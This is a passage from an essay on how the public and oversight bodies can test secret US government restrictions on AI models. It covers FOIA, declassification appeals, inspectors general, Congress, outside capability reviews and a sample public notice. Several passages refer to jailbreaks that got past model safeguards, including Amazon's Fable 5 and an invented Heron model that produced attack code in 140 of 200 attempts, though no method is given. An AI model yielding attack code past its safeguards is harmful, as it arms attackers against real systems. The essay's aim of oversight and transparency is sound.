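Another ground is the statute in the index, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects threat warnings and defenses that companies share with the government. It doesn't obviously cover seven pages of rules that the government wrote itself. The privileges protect internal advice, but in 2013 a judge in Washington refused to let the government use one of them to withhold an unclassified foreign aid directive that President Obama had issued and officials had distributed widely. She objected to governing by "secret law." If the framework turns out to be unclassified, that ruling is probably Protect Democracy's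 best argument, especially since officials went over the framework with companies that have their own interests in it.

The government has a better case for hiding the partners' names, because it took them from customer lists that the laboratories had submitted in confidence. No judge had ruled on any of these grounds by early November.

The index still shows that officials were sending laboratories lists of approved partners by June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so the approvals began before the rules were finished. The only record officials cited on legal authority is a draft executive order, which suggests that their search found no separate legal opinion. They also listed no terms for taking part in Gold Eagle.

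The refusal came twelve weeks after the request, which was fast for FOIA. The backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal 2025, and the Education Department took 171 days on average to answer a simple one, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. The order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days. FOIA can therefore help people learn later whether an order was justified, but it can't do much for anyone while the order is in force.

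### Declassification appeals

Anyone may also ask an agency to review whether a particular document still needs to be secret. If the agency refuses twice, the requester can appeal to a panel of senior officials from several departments and the National Archives. Most of the panel's members come from agencies that classify a lot of information, but it has released at least part of the withheld material in most of the appeals it has decided.

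This route suits historians better than AI companies. Appeals can take years, and the requester has to identify the document. The panel does not take documents that are in litigation, which rules out the framework for now. The process also exempts papers written by the sitting president's own staff. It could work well for a laboratory's report on a model that the developer has retired, because the model's jailbreak no longer threatens anyone.

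### Inspectors general and Congress

Each large department has an inspector general, a watchdog with a legal right to see its records, including classified ones. The Commerce Department's inspector general could find out whether anyone at CAISI tested Amazon's jailbreak before June 12, and what they told Lutnick. In a similar investigation, the Justice Department's inspector general found the errors in the applications to wiretap Carter Page. The public got a report of more than 400 pages with some passages blacked out, but the investigation took about 20 months.

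Inspectors general are independent only as far as the president tolerates it. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's. A judge ruled that September that the firings were illegal but did not reinstate them. The defense secretary can also stop the department's inspector general from investigating matters that involve sensitive operations or intelligence, though he has to tell Congress.

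Members of Congress can see classified information without a clearance because they are elected. They can question officials in briefings and, unlike a judge, can do so before anybody sues, but they can't repeat the answers. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He could not explain why, and most people found out two years later from Edward Snowden's leaks. A member who learned that the evidence against a model was weak would also be unable to explain why in public. The member could still block a bill or question an official in open session about something unclassified, such as whether the agency had tested any rival models.

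Congress could also require more testing, but this would not necessarily tell the public more. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar companies from deploying the most advanced models unless they took part in an Energy Department testing program. The program would include classified tests and give developers formal reports. That would be a large improvement for a company that now learns of a problem from a letter. But the public would still need a rule requiring the department to publish its results, at least as success rates.

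### What outsiders can measure

The public can check some claims about a model without seeing the government's secret evidence, because other people have measured the same ability. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026, citing its skill at hacking, skeptics suspected the claim was marketing. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It could not tell how much the model had improved at finding flaws in practice.

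At the earlier rate of progress, a model this good at exploiting flaws would have arrived around November. This supports the official's June statement that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. It also suggests that the lead would be short, and by December OpenAI's models were breaking into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network. An agency that restricts one developer's model because of such a lead probably gains only months, and it should say how it plans to use them.

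Finding flaws was understandably harder to judge than exploiting them. Testers can measure exploitation on old flaws, where the attack either works or doesn't. To judge how well Mythos finds flaws, an outsider would need to know which new ones it had found and whether cheaper tools would have found them too. Anthropic could not describe most of the new flaws because they were still unpatched.

Epoch AI's method depends on what developers and testers have chosen to publish, and it couldn't have settled the dispute over Fable 5, which was mostly about safeguards.

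### Which premises the public can test now

The public is in the best position to test whether a model gives attackers an advantage. Researchers can run the same tasks on any models open to the public, and they need only a rough idea of what the tasks are. With the names of the models and a list of publicly known flaws, a university group could probably have repeated most of Anthropic's June comparison in about a week.

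Outsiders have much less chance of testing whether the behavior is real and repeatable. Fable 5 was offline while the order lasted and came back with a new safety classifier, so an outsider who obtained Amazon's prompts could not have tried them on the system that worried the officials.

People can easily debate whether a restriction fits the danger once they can read the restriction. In June they could read one only because Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter. They still can't read the framework, so outsiders can't judge whether 30 days is too long or whether the storage rules make sense.

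The public can hardly test claims about the harm a model is likely to cause. The federal cybersecurity agency keeps a public list of security flaws that attackers have used, and a wave of new entries after a jailbreak would be a bad sign. But attackers can go unnoticed for months, so a lack of new entries proves little, and the entries don't show which tool wrote the attack.

### A public version worth having

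Agencies sometimes publish a substantive version of a secret assessment. In January 2017, American intelligence agencies released an unclassified report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. They said its conclusions matched the classified version's, but they left out the sources. According to the report, the CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Russia had tried to help Trump win, while the National Security Agency had only "moderate confidence." Readers could not check the evidence, but unlike readers of the 2002 paper on Iraq's aluminum tubes, they could see what the agencies disagreed about.

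A public notice about Heron, the invented model, could go further because much of the case rests on a test:

> We have restricted the May 2 release of Heron 3.1. With its public safeguards on, one method got attack code from it in 140 of 200 attempts. On the same tasks, with prompts adapted to each model, Egret 4 wrote such code 3 times in 200 and Plover 2 did so 5 times. A second laboratory repeated the Heron test and got attack code 131 times. One of its engineers, a specialist in control systems, thinks our simulator was easier to attack than real equipment. Based on a single source, we have moderate confidence that a foreign group knows the method. We asked the developer to block it and expect this to take a month. The order ends on July 1 unless we renew it and explain why. The source is classified. We will also withhold the method, which is not classified, until the developer has fixed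 the flaw. A fingerprint of the full file is below.

Because attackers would also read the notice, it leaves out the industrial machinery mentioned in the summary for Heron's developer. Researchers could still test Egret and Plover on their own hacking tasks to see whether the gap looks plausible. Engineers would ask about the simulator, and might discover the missing password check within days. A reporter could ask why one source was enough, and on July 1 anyone could see whether the order had ended. Years later, people could use the fingerprint to check whether the file had changed.

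Even in an emergency, an afternoon should be enough to write the notice if officials have run the tests, because nearly every fact in it is already in the laboratory's report. If they haven't, they could publish the order with the test results marked as pending, since the public also ought to know that the tests haven't been run.
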